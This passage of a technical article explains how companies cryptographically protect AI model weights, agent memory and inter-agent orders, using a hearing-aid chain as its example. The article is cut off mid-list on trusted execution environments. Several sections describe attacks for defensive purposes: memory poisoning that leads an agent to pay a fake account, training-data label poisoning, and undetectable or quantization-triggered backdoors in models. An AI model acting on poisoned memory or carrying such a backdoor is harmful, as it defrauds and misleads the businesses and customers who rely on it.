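# Cryptographic protection of AI model weights, agent memory and messages between AI agents

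## What is to be protected, and the cryptography used to protect it

Cryptography provides methods for keeping data secret and detecting changes to it. Companies that run AI systems apply these methods to three assets. The first is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The second is agent memory. An AI agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out tasks, and its memory is the records it stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. The third is the messages in which agents send one another orders, offers and permissions, often between different companies.

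For example, a chain of hearing-aid shops might use an AI agent that runs a private model, which the company trained further on its own fitting records. The agent keeps notes on the severity of each customer's hearing loss, the device they wear and their complaints. It orders stock from a manufacturer's AI agent.

### What theft and alteration would do

A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, and the shops may never notice because the original stays in place. The thief can also retrain the model to comply with requests the company taught it to refuse, search at leisure for inputs that make it misbehave, and try to extract fitting records from it. Someone who can alter the weights on the company's own system can do harm without copying them. The altered model might recommend one brand more often than the hearing tests justify, or behave normally until a chosen phrase appears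 in a message.

Anyone who steals the customer notes learns health information about named people. If an attacker alters the notes, the harm comes later, when the agent acts on them. For example, an attacker might get the agent to store the line "the manufacturer now takes payment at a new account". A month later, the agent retrieves the line, treats it as an established fact and pays the attacker. Security researchers call this memory poisoning, and an attacker can do it without breaking in if the agent writes down what strangers tell it. Restoring an old copy of the memory can be just as harmful, for instance when it erases the record that a customer withdrew consent.

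An eavesdropper on the orders learns prices and volumes. An attacker who can change them can increase an order from 40 devices to 400 or redirect the delivery. Even an attacker who can only record and resend messages can make the manufacturer ship the same valid order twice.

Cryptographic protection can have four aims. Confidentiality means that only the intended readers can read the data. Integrity means that nobody can change the data unnoticed. Authenticity means that the data comes from the party it appears to come from. Attribution means that the recipient can also prove the origin to an outsider, so the manufacturer could show a court that the shops' agent ordered 400 devices. Encryption alone provides only confidentiality. With many ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted text, so an attacker who knows the layout of an order form can change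 the quantity without being able to read it.

How hard these aims are to achieve depends on where the data is. Data at rest sits on a disk, data in transit crosses a network, and data in use is in a processor's memory while a program works on it. Encryption protects data at rest and in transit well. Data in use is harder to protect because ordinary computation works on unencrypted numbers, so the weights must be decrypted on some machine. The known remedies are processors that isolate a region of memory and attest to the software inside it, and methods for computing on encrypted numbers, which are far slower than ordinary computation.

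### Hashes, trees and shared keys

A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common one, produces 32 bytes. *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism*, a federal standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines two properties of hash functions: it is infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, or to find two inputs that produce the same output. An operator can therefore check a 200-gigabyte weight file before each start by comparing its 32-byte hash with a stored one. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who can replace both the file and the stored hash will pass the comparison.

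A Merkle tree extends the idea to many items. The company hashes each of 1,000 customer notes, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, the root. To prove that a note belongs to the set, it provides the note and the neighbouring hash at each level, which is ten hashes, or 320 bytes, however long the other notes are. Sie (2026), in *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum*, builds such trees over sensor readings with two precautions that apply equally to notes. Records and internal nodes get different prefixes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a node as a record. Each record can also carry a random salt, because an attacker could otherwise guess short, predictable entries ("moderate loss, left ear") and check the guesses against published hashes.

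A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the same key can recompute the tag to check whether the message has changed. NIST approves several MAC algorithms, including HMAC, which uses a hash function, and AES-CMAC, which uses the block cipher AES. A MAC suits the shops' own memory, where one company writes and reads every record. But if the shops and the manufacturer share a key, a tag can't prove to a court which of them made it, because either could have.

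Authenticated encryption hides data and detects changes to it in one operation. AES-256-GCM takes a 32-byte key, a 12-byte number called a nonce, and the data. It returns ciphertext of the same length as the data plus a 16-byte tag, and decryption fails with an error if anything has changed. Storing the nonce and tag adds 28 bytes per record. The scheme also accepts associated data, which stays readable but is covered by the tag. If the associated data includes a customer number, for example, a note moved from one customer's file to another's will fail to decrypt. The surrounding system has to prevent nonce reuse, because using a nonce twice with the same key exposes information about both texts and allows forgeries. It also has to prevent rollback, in which an attacker replaces a record with an older version, because the old record and its tag remain valid. One AES-GCM call can encrypt at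 most about 69 gigabytes, so a larger weight file has to be split into numbered chunks.

The encryption key must also be protected. In envelope encryption, a program encrypts the file with a new data key, and a separate key service encrypts that data key with a master key that never leaves the service. The encrypted data key can be stored beside the file. Changing the master key then requires re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key, not the 200-gigabyte file. The service can also log every request and refuse suspicious ones. However, an intruder who takes over the program that normally loads the model can still obtain the data key from the service.

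### Signatures and key encapsulation

Shared keys work badly between companies with no prior relationship. Public-key cryptography instead gives each party a public key and a private key. To make a digital signature, the owner signs with the private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the public key. Since only the owner could have made the signature, it provides attribution, which a MAC cannot. Signature schemes hash the message first, so signing a huge weight file takes little longer than reading it.

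Cryptographers define the security of signatures through a game. The attacker gets the public key and may ask the owner to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message that the owner never signed. A scheme is unforgeable under chosen-message attack if no attacker with feasible computing power wins with more than negligible probability.

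The definition of unforgeability assumes that the private key stays with its owner and that the verifier holds the right public key. It also assumes that the owner signs any message submitted. An intruder who cannot copy the shops' key but can make their server sign a false order has therefore not broken the signature scheme under this definition. Unforgeability also does not stop anyone from reusing a genuine signature. Lie and Marsh (2026), in *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains*, argue that the signed text must itself bind the context. For payments, they list the network, the signer's role, the algorithm and a number that prevents replay. An order between agents would need the recipient, an order number and a date for the same reason.

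For secrecy between strangers the usual tool is a key encapsulation mechanism (KEM). NIST, in its *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms* (2025), describes three stages with the customary characters Alice and Bob:

1. Alice generates a private decapsulation key and a public encapsulation key.
2. Bob uses the public key to generate a shared secret key and a ciphertext, and sends Alice the ciphertext.
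3. Alice recovers the same secret key from the ciphertext with her private key.

Both then switch to authenticated encryption, which is much faster for long data. Agreement on a key is not enough for security, as NIST shows with a deliberately useless scheme named DONOTUSE. Bob sends the secret in the clear, so both sides always end up with the same key, but anyone listening can get it too.

The standard to aim for is security under chosen-ciphertext attack. The attacker sees the public key, one ciphertext, and either the real shared key or a random string. The attacker may also submit any other ciphertext to Alice and see what key comes out. Allowing these queries makes sense because a server on the internet processes whatever strangers send it. The scheme is secure if the attacker cannot tell the real key from the random string noticeably better than by guessing.

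This guarantee, too, holds only while the keys are properly managed. NIST requires operators to secure the devices that run the algorithms and hold the private keys. It also requires Bob to have assurance, when he uses a long-lived public key, that the key belongs to Alice. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute their own public key and receive the secret, even though the cryptography works correctly. NIST's validation laboratories cannot test whether either requirement is met.

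### What a quantum computer changes

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve schemes, such as X25519 for key exchange and ECDSA for signatures, rely on the related discrete logarithm problem. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm solves both problems efficiently on a large quantum computer. To factor a number, it finds how often the remainders repeat when successive powers of another number are divided by it. For example, the powers of 7 divided by 15 leave the remainders 7, 4, 13, 1 and then start over, so the period is 4. Half the period gives 7² = 49, which leaves a remainder of 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. No practical method is known for finding the period on an ordinary computer for a 617-digit number, the size used in common RSA keys. A quantum computer with enough reliable qubits could find it and compute the private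 key from the public one.

Quantum computers weaken symmetric ciphers and hash functions much less than public-key cryptography. *NIST PQC The Road Ahead* (Moody, 2023) lists all of NIST's existing public-key standards as vulnerable, and AES and the SHA family as affected "less dramatically". Lov Grover's quantum search algorithm finds one item among N in about √N steps. It reduces a search for an AES-128 key from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, and for an AES-256 key from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible. Finding an input that produces a given SHA-256 hash also takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Grover's steps must run one after another, so a hundred quantum computers together are only ten times as fast as one. A weight file encrypted with AES-256 therefore needs no new cipher, but the RSA or elliptic-curve step that protected its key is vulnerable.

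That step puts data at risk before any such computer exists, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum-Safe Security* (Chhetri, Somvanshi and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason migration is urgent. Upgrading the encryption later does not protect traffic that has already been recorded. How much this matters depends on how long the secret keeps its value. The shops' model may be obsolete in ten years, but a customer's medical history will still be private, so the notes are the stronger reason to change the key exchange early.

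To forge a signature, by contrast, an attacker needs a quantum computer when the forged signature is checked, and until then the owner can replace the keys and sign everything again. Once old keys are breakable, an attacker can backdate a forgery, so an old signature is proof only if an independent timestamp shows that it existed before then. Some verifiers are also hard to update, such as the field sensors that Sie studied, which will still be producing records when quantum attacks become feasible.

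Post-quantum schemes run on ordinary computers and are meant to withstand attacks by quantum ones. Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 requires US agencies to use post-quantum key establishment on high-value and high-impact systems by the end of 2030, and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). NIST published its plan for the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. The plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). NIST also accepts hybrid schemes, which require more computation but combine an old and a new algorithm so that an attacker must break both. Crypto-agility is the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the system.

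### A lattice encryption small enough to do by hand

Most post-quantum standards are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The underlying problem, learning with errors, is like solving school algebra equations whose given answers are slightly wrong. In the following toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

The manufacturer's agent picks the secret pair (3, 5). It then picks four random pairs, multiplies each with the secret, and adds a small error of −1, 0 or 1:

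- (2, 7): 2·3 + 7·5 = 41, remainder 18, error +1, published value 19
- (10, 4): 10·3 + 4·5 = 50, remainder 4, error −1, published value 3
- (6, 13): 6·3 + 13·5 = 83, remainder 14, error +1, published value 15
- (9, 1): 9·3 + 1·5 = 32, remainder 9, error 0, published value 9

The pairs and the published values form the public key. To send one bit, the shops' agent picks some of the lines at random, say all except (10, 4), and adds them up. The pairs sum to (17, 21) and the values to 43. The agent would leave 43 unchanged to send a 0, but to send a 1 it adds 11, which is about half of 23. The total is then 54, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, so the ciphertext is (17, 21) together with 8.

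The manufacturer's agent multiplies (17, 21) by its secret and gets 156, which is 18 modulo 23. It then subtracts this from 8 and gets −10, which is 13 modulo 23. The result would have been exactly 11 without errors, but the errors in the chosen lines added 2. Since 13 is much closer to 11 than to 0 or 23, the bit is 1. Four errors of at most 1 shift the result by at most 4, and rounding still gives the correct bit for shifts of up to 5.

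The errors prevent an eavesdropper from finding the secret with ordinary algebra. If the published values were exact, two lines would be enough to solve for it. Solving the first two lines as if they were exact gives (21, 0), far from the actual secret, (3, 5). An attacker can still break this toy example by trying all 529 possible secrets. With hundreds of unknowns, there are far too many secrets to try, and even the best known attacks are far from practical when the sizes are well chosen.

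The toy example also shows why chosen-ciphertext security matters. An attacker sends the pair (1, 0) with a number v and observes which bit the receiver obtains. The receiver computes v − 3. For v = 8 the result is 5, which rounds to 0, and for v = 9 it is 6, which rounds to 1. The value of v at which the bit flips reveals the first half of the secret, and the pair (0, 1) reveals the other half in the same way. ML-KEM, the lattice KEM that NIST standardized, prevents this attack by making the sender derive all random choices from the value being sent. The receiver decrypts, repeats the encryption, and compares the result with what arrived. If they differ, the receiver continues with an unrelated key, from which the attacker learns nothing.

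At a safe size, a naive version of the scheme with 768 unknowns and 768 equations would need a table of 589,824 numbers in its public key. ML-KEM replaces single numbers with polynomials that have 256 coefficients modulo 3,329, and multiplies them modulo X²⁵⁶ + 1. Multiplying by X moves every coefficient up one place and brings the last one round to the front with its sign reversed, so one polynomial can replace a 256-by-256 table. ML-KEM-768 needs only a 3-by-3 arrangement of polynomials, or 2,304 numbers, which both sides can generate from a 32-byte seed. The public key consists of that seed and three more polynomials, which take up 1,152 bytes at 12 bits per coefficient. The total of 1,184 bytes matches the size in Project Eleven's *PQ Crypto Registry*. One ciphertext carries 256 bits. Cryptographers call this structure a module lattice. Its regularity might also help attackers, but *Answering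 your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the quantum algorithms Anthropic posted in late 2026 are not practical at the standard sizes.

### Signatures from hashes alone

Signatures can be built from hash functions instead of lattices. In the simplest design, the signer generates two random secrets for each of the 256 bits of a message hash and publishes the hashes of all 512 secrets. To sign, the signer reveals one secret from each pair, chosen by the corresponding bit of the message hash. Each key can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets and let a forger combine them to sign other messages. XMSS places many one-time keys under a Merkle tree and publishes only the root and a seed. A tree of height 10 allows 1,024 signatures.

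The signer must then keep an accurate count of the one-time keys it has used. According to Sie, a key can be reused if the power fails before the counter is saved to disk, if a backup is restored, or if a device is cloned. Cloud servers are prone to this because operators routinely copy them and restore them from snapshots. Lie and Marsh advise discarding any key whose status is uncertain after a crash. SLH-DSA avoids the counter by choosing at random among an enormous number of keys, each of which tolerates a few uses, but its signatures are large and signing is slow.

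### Sizes, speeds and standards

Sie measured the signature timings below in 2026 on one core of an Intel Xeon server processor. That benchmark did not include key exchange, so the table gives only an order of magnitude for X25519 and ML-KEM, which both typically take a few hundredths of a millisecond per operation on such hardware. The sizes come from the standards, except that FN-DSA has no final standard yet, so the table uses the sizes of Falcon, the design behind it. NIST's security categories run from 1, about as hard to break as AES-128, to 5, about as hard as AES-256.

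| Scheme | Category | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext or signature (bytes) | Time (ms) | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | none | 32 | 32 | a few hundredths | RFC 7748; not quantum-safe |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | 1,184 | 1,088 | a few hundredths | FIPS 203, final since August 2024 |
| ECDSA P-256 | none | 64 | 64 | sign 0.022, verify 0.070 | FIPS 186; deprecated after 2030 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2 | 1,312 | 2,420 | sign 0.061, verify 0.018 | FIPS 204, final since August 2024 |
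| ML-DSA-65 | 3 | 1,952 | 3,309 | sign 0.089, verify 0.029 | FIPS 204 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 5 | 2,592 | 4,627 | sign 0.106, verify 0.042 | FIPS 204 |
| FN-DSA-512 | 1 | 897 | about 656 | sign 0.207, verify 0.036 | FIPS 206, in development |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 1 | 32 | 7,856 | sign 476, verify 0.51 | FIPS 205, final since August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 1 | 32 | 17,088 | sign 22.9, verify 1.53 | FIPS 205 |
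| XMSS, height 10 | 5 | 64 | 2,500 | sign 10.5, verify 1.32 | SP 800-208, approved; needs a counter |

FN-DSA has the smallest post-quantum signatures in the table, but its signing step uses floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to implement securely on small devices. NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), last updated in June 2026, lists the FN-DSA standard as still in development, and Lie and Marsh cite an expected date of late 2026 or early 2027. NIST is also adding options that are not based on module lattices. In March 2025 it selected HQC, a KEM based on error-correcting codes, and in April 2026 it published a draft of further SLH-DSA variants for keys that sign only a limited number of times.

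Speed is hardly an obstacle for the lattice schemes. ML-DSA-44 signs about three times more slowly than ECDSA P-256 and verifies almost four times faster, but both operations take negligible time compared with the seconds an agent spends generating text. Operators will notice the size of the signatures, but only for some assets. Even the largest signature in the table adds a negligible amount to a 200-gigabyte weight file, whereas signatures make up most of the size of short signed memory records. Sie's sensor readings are 116 bytes long, about the length of a brief customer note, and each grows to 2,536 bytes with an ML-DSA-44 signature.

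Signing the root of a Merkle tree over many records recovers most of that. Sie's devices send 140 bytes per reading with one signature per 100 readings, and 118 bytes with one per 1,000. However, a record has no signature until its batch is complete, and if the device fails before then, it loses the records it has not yet passed on. For customer notes that the agent may need again within minutes, the shops would have to keep batches small or protect new notes with a MAC until the next root is signed.

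## Signing a released model with the OpenSSF specification

A publisher releases a model only a few times a year, so the publisher does not need the batching that keeps signed customer notes small. One signature can cover hundreds of gigabytes, but a model is a folder of files rather than a single message, so publisher and customer have to agree on exactly what the signature covers. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for the security of open-source software, released a format for this in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as working with any type and size of model and with several kinds of key.

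### From a folder of files to a signature

Suppose the hearing-aid shops obtain a base model from a publisher before training it further. It consists of 80 weight files of 5 GB each, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. Signing and verification work as follows:

1. The publisher's signing tool computes a hash of every file, for example with SHA-256. It can also cut large files into shards and hash each shard.
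2. The tool lists every path with its hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The publisher puts the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them in a separate file beside the model. The model files stay as they were.
5. Before loading the model, the shops' tool checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the result with the manifest.

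Verification fails if an attacker has changed any file listed in the manifest. The signature covers the whole manifest, so an attacker also cannot combine the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another. Files outside the manifest are not protected. For example, the command for checking a Granite model in IBM's *Signature verification* skips Git's own files, which is harmless as long as the loading program reads nothing from them.

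The signature check has to come before loading because, as Google (2025) warns, attackers can exploit some model file formats to run code on the customer's machine as soon as a program opens the file. OpenSSF recommends checking a model when someone uploads it to a model hub, when a company selects it for deployment, and when a developer uses it as the input for another model. The reference tool for verification has itself had a bug that made it report success after verification had failed, which version 1.0.1 fixed, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

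### Keys, identities and a public log

In the simplest arrangement, the publisher has a long-lived key pair. It guards the private key, ideally in a hardware device, and gives customers the public key or a certificate for it. In the instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the customer downloads the certificate from NVIDIA's model catalogue server. An attacker who controlled that server could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and the check would still succeed. Customers can avoid this by confirming the certificate once through another channel and keeping their own copy.

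Alternatively, the publisher can use Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, to sign with an identity instead of a long-lived key. An employee or automated build system at the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The signing tool generates a new key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the account. The tool then signs the manifest and records the signing in a public log called Rekor, after which it no longer needs the private key.

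The shops then check for an account name instead of a particular key. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the reference tool, requires them to specify the account and login provider they expect. Otherwise anyone with a Google account could produce an acceptable signature. The Rekor log is an append-only Merkle tree, so a short proof can show that it contains the signing event. The certificate has usually expired by the time the shops check the model, so they also need the log's timestamp to show that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

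A thief who takes over the publisher's account can still sign a malicious model. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes the same weakness in software registries, where a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. But the log makes the thief's signature public, so a publisher that watches the log for its own name can discover a release it never made. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* makes the same point about rogue insiders. Short-lived certificates are meant to limit the damage from a stolen login, but this protection depends on correct code. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a Sigstore flaw that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

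### Who signs, and with which algorithms

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue with the OpenSSF format. Its example of a signed entry is Llama 3.1, a 131 GB model that Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, but showing that they match what Meta released would require a signature from Meta. IBM signs its Granite models through its own login provider and calls the feature experimental. The reference tool is still in alpha.

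The tool does not yet support post-quantum signatures. The documentation for version 1.1.1, the latest as of May 2026, covers only elliptic-curve keys. A publisher could use separate software to add an ML-DSA signature over the same manifest, but customers would also need separate software to check it.

Sigstore's services are also still in transition. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) explains that the developers had hard-coded ECDSA P-256 and SHA-256 almost everywhere. Operators can now choose among fixed combinations of algorithms. The verifier accepts only the combinations its own settings allow, because an attacker could otherwise submit a file that names a weak algorithm or none. Trail of Bits has also written an implementation of ML-DSA in Go, the language of the Sigstore services, but Sigstore (2025) plans to leave its public service unchanged until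 Go's own cryptography library contains a reliable, vetted one.

*Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, May 2026) presents three prototypes. All three leave the signature on the artifact classical and protect the services around it. The least disruptive one adds ML-DSA signatures to the timestamps and checkpoints of Sigstore's log; checkpoints are signed summaries of the whole log. An attacker with a quantum computer could still forge a certificate, but would have to enter it in a log they cannot secretly rewrite. Hayden-IO, a Sigstore maintainer, makes the same argument for starting with the log. Protecting the log does not help publishers who sign with an ordinary key and no log, because a forgery would leave no public trace.

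Conner's prototypes enlarge the file containing the signature and its proofs from 6.5 KB to between 15.1 and 43.6 KB. The increase is negligible beside the size of a model, but it is a problem for the log, which keeps entries for a huge number of small software packages. One prototype therefore puts a single post-quantum signature on a batch of certificates, which adds a delay while the batch fills and requires all clients to support a new format. In *Simplicity through Transparency*, a 2026 conference talk, Blauzvern also presents a redesign centred on the log as something Sigstore will provide in future.

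### Hashing takes longer than signing

SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, and each step uses the result of the previous one, so extra processor cores cannot speed up a single hash. The shops' 400 GB model has 6.25 billion such blocks. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that a CPU needs 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB in sequence. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second.

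They also object to the CPU on security grounds. The CPU hashes the weights and then passes them to the GPU, which runs the model, so an attacker with access to memory could alter them in between. Their design does the hashing on the GPU:

1. It divides the model into chunks and hashes many of them in parallel.
2. It combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and compares the root with the expected value.
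3. If the model is larger than the GPU's memory, it loads one chunk at a time and keeps only the hashes.

A partial update requires recomputing only the affected branches of the tree. However, the example code hashes the file and then opens it a second time to load it, so an attacker who swaps the file between the two steps would go unnoticed.

The best speed measurements come from *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system that hashes weights once they are in GPU memory. Each GPU thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes, and further threads combine the results in pairs. A model's layers are scattered across GPU memory, and copying them into one place first would need another 8.6 GB of memory for GPT2-XL, the largest model tested. Sentry uses a lookup table of addresses instead, and its fastest variant needs only 54 MB extra.

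The CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function. Sentry was 269 times faster with SHA-3. With SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, it was at most 30 times faster on the main test card, an RTX A6000, and 52 times faster on an A100, a data-centre card. These ratios overstate the GPU's advantage, because the CPU hashed the model as one stream although it had 64 cores. Hashing shards on all the cores would remove much of the difference.

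An early version of Sigstore's documentation for the reference tool gives signing times of 2.1 seconds for a 14 GB model and 1 second for an 8 KB file. Processing the model's data therefore took about 1.1 seconds, or roughly 12 GB per second. The documentation does not name the hardware, and few single disks could deliver data that fast.

The table applies these speeds to the 400 GB model. The signature figures are Sie's server timings and the standard sizes. The GPU row is an extrapolation from an 8.6 GB model.

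| Step | Time | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 as one stream on a CPU | 140 to 290 s | 32 |
| Shards in parallel on a CPU, 12 GB/s | 33 s | about 100 per shard |
| SHA-256 tree at the speed of one A100, weights already loaded | 3 to 6 s | 32 |
| ECDSA P-256 signature | 0.00002 s | 64 |
| ML-DSA-65 signature | 0.00009 s | 3,309 |
| SLH-DSA-128s signature | 0.48 s | 7,856 |

Publishers of large models have no performance reason to avoid post-quantum signatures. Hashing the 400 GB model as one stream takes more than a million times as long as making the ML-DSA-65 signature, and even SLH-DSA-128s adds less than half a second. Reading the files from a disk that delivers 7 GB per second also takes almost a minute, whichever processor does the hashing. With 1 GB shards, the manifest is about 40 KB, several times the size of either post-quantum signature.

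GPU hashing works only if the publisher has signed the root of Sentry's tree, which differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file. The check takes place after loading, so it is safe only with file formats that cannot run code when opened.

### Signing the training data

An attacker who alters the training data can harm a model before anyone signs it. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings. Changing the label of 48 recordings from "truck" to "car" made the network classify 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, on average over three training runs. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up less than 3% of the recordings, so even misclassifying all of them would barely change overall accuracy. The 48 labels were 0.5% of all the data but about a quarter of the truck recordings used for training, so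 the result does not show that changing 0.5% of the labels is enough to corrupt a common class.

Dahme proposes signing the training data. For each recording, a program computes one hash over the identifier, the label, the hash of the sound file and the hash of the features computed from that file. The resulting hashes form the leaves of a Merkle tree, and the data owner signs the root with ML-DSA-65. The training program recomputes the root and stops if it does not match the signed one. This detects labels changed after signing. If a dishonest annotator changes them earlier, the owner signs the wrong labels and the check succeeds.

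Large training runs usually shuffle their data, which is awkward for a tree with a fixed order. Sentry instead adds up the hashes of the individual items, so the order doesn't matter. But the sum is complete only after a full pass through the dataset, when the model has already learned from any altered items. The sum is also short, with 32 numbers of 16 bits each. Known methods can find different sets of items with the same short sum, which is why Folly, the software library on which Gan and Ghodsi based their method, uses about a thousand numbers.

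Dahme cites a "harvest now, forge later" threat as the reason for choosing ML-DSA. An attacker archives signed manifests today and forges poisoned versions once a quantum computer can recover the signing key. But archiving helps the attacker little, because a forger needs only the public key, which the owner publishes anyway.

The owner can sign the manifests again before quantum attacks become possible, and customers must then reject the old key. A trusted timestamp, in which an independent service signs the manifest's hash together with the date, also protects old manifests. Many of these services sign with RSA or elliptic curves, so the owner must have a post-quantum timestamp cover the old ones in time, or publish the Merkle root where many independent parties keep copies.

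*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) relies on ECDSA and timestamps for signed training data and would need this kind of maintenance. It is an individual's proposal to the internet standards body IETF, and it expired in October 2026. Dahme's argument is strongest where nobody will do the maintenance, such as when the owner has gone out of business or the checking device has a fixed key. If the shops may have to prove in 15 years which fitting records went into their model, signing with ML-DSA now saves them from relying on later renewals. One signature per dataset adds almost no overhead, so ML-DSA is a sensible choice even if the threat is remote.

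### What a valid signature leaves open

Anyone can check that a signed model is the one the publisher released, but the publisher may have planted a backdoor in it. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir studied this case in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their definition, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer change the classifier's answer for almost any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no computationally feasible test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing.

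Their first theorem covers testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It assumes that unforgeable digital signatures exist and that inputs have enough detail to hide one. The trainer adds a check that changes the classifier's answer only when small variations in the input encode a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The shops could therefore run millions of hearing tests through the altered model without noticing anything. The theorem does not guarantee that the check stays hidden from someone who studies the weights.

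The paper also proves a stronger result for testers who have all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks. The main example is random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through many randomly chosen cosine waves and trains only the final layer. The dishonest trainer follows the method but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution. Adding a secret pattern to the input then flips the sign of nearly every wave, which flips the model's answer. Detecting the different distribution is as hard as solving a continuous version of learning with errors, the lattice problem from the toy encryption example.

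This stronger theorem does not cover large language models, in which training changes all the weights. The paper also shows that a backdoor's effect can still be limited by averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. If the shops do discover a backdoor, the publisher's signature lets them prove who released the model.

Weights can also change after a successful check. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar used this attack to cause eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, the same type of GPU that Gan and Ghodsi used. A single flip reduced the accuracy of an image classifier from about 80% to 0.1%. One bit can do this because 16-bit weights store a number's scale separately from its digits, and flipping the highest bit of the scale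 can turn 0.01 into 655.

The attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU, as another cloud customer might. The experiments covered image classifiers, not language models. Error-correcting memory repairs single bit flips, and NVIDIA advised customers to switch it on. The shops could also regularly rehash the loaded weights to detect a lasting change, but the model might have given wrong answers since the last check.

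The publisher's signature no longer matches once the shops train the model further on their own fitting records, because training changes the weights and therefore the hashes. The shops have to check the publisher's signature before training and sign the result themselves. If they train only a small add-on and leave the original weights untouched, the old signature remains valid for those weights. But Spoczynski and Melara point out that someone must then also verify the add-on and bind it to the original weights, since an attacker could otherwise attach a different one.

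Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, also requires a new signature because it produces different files. Going from 16 to 4 bits reduces 400 GB to about 100 GB. Under Sharif's draft, whoever converts the model would sign a record of the tool, the hashes of both versions and the rounding error in each layer. Unusually large errors could reveal tampering. But an attacker who controls the original weights can choose them so that the model behaves well at full precision and badly after ordinary rounding. Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7% for poisoning quantized models. If the conversion is honest, the rounding errors are still normal and every signature is valid, so the shops also have to test the quantized version they will run.

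## Encrypted weights that only an approved machine can open

A signature reveals changes to a model but does not stop anyone from copying it. Once the shops have trained their 400 GB model further on fitting records, they want to keep it secret and still run it on rented GPUs in a cloud data centre. Encrypting the stored files does not protect the weights in use, because an administrator of an ordinary server could read them from memory while the model runs.

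A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose memory the hardware isolates or encrypts so that even the operating system cannot read it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed report of the software running there. The owner of the weights can therefore withhold the decryption key until an attestation shows that the machine is running approved software.

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for this kind of protection. It proposed six security measures, including one for accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, the aim was to verify accelerators cryptographically and keep weights encrypted until they are loaded. In June 2025, *Confidential Inference Systems*, by Anthropic and the security company Pattern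 Labs (now Irregular), set out a full design.

### How the key reaches the machine

Under this design, the shops' weights would pass through six steps, each of which requires trust in someone:

1. The shops encrypt the weight files with a data key, and a key service encrypts the data key with its master key. They must trust everyone with access to the training machine, which holds an unencrypted copy until they delete it.
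2. They put the encrypted files and the encrypted data key in cloud storage. They need to trust the storage provider only to keep the files available.
3. The cloud provider starts a small program, the loader, inside a TEE. The hardware hashes the software as it starts, and the result is called a measurement. The shops must trust whoever wrote, reviewed and built the loader.
4. The loader generates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the temporary public key, and the GPU signs a report of its own. The shops must trust the chip makers, who designed the isolation and vouch for the signing keys.
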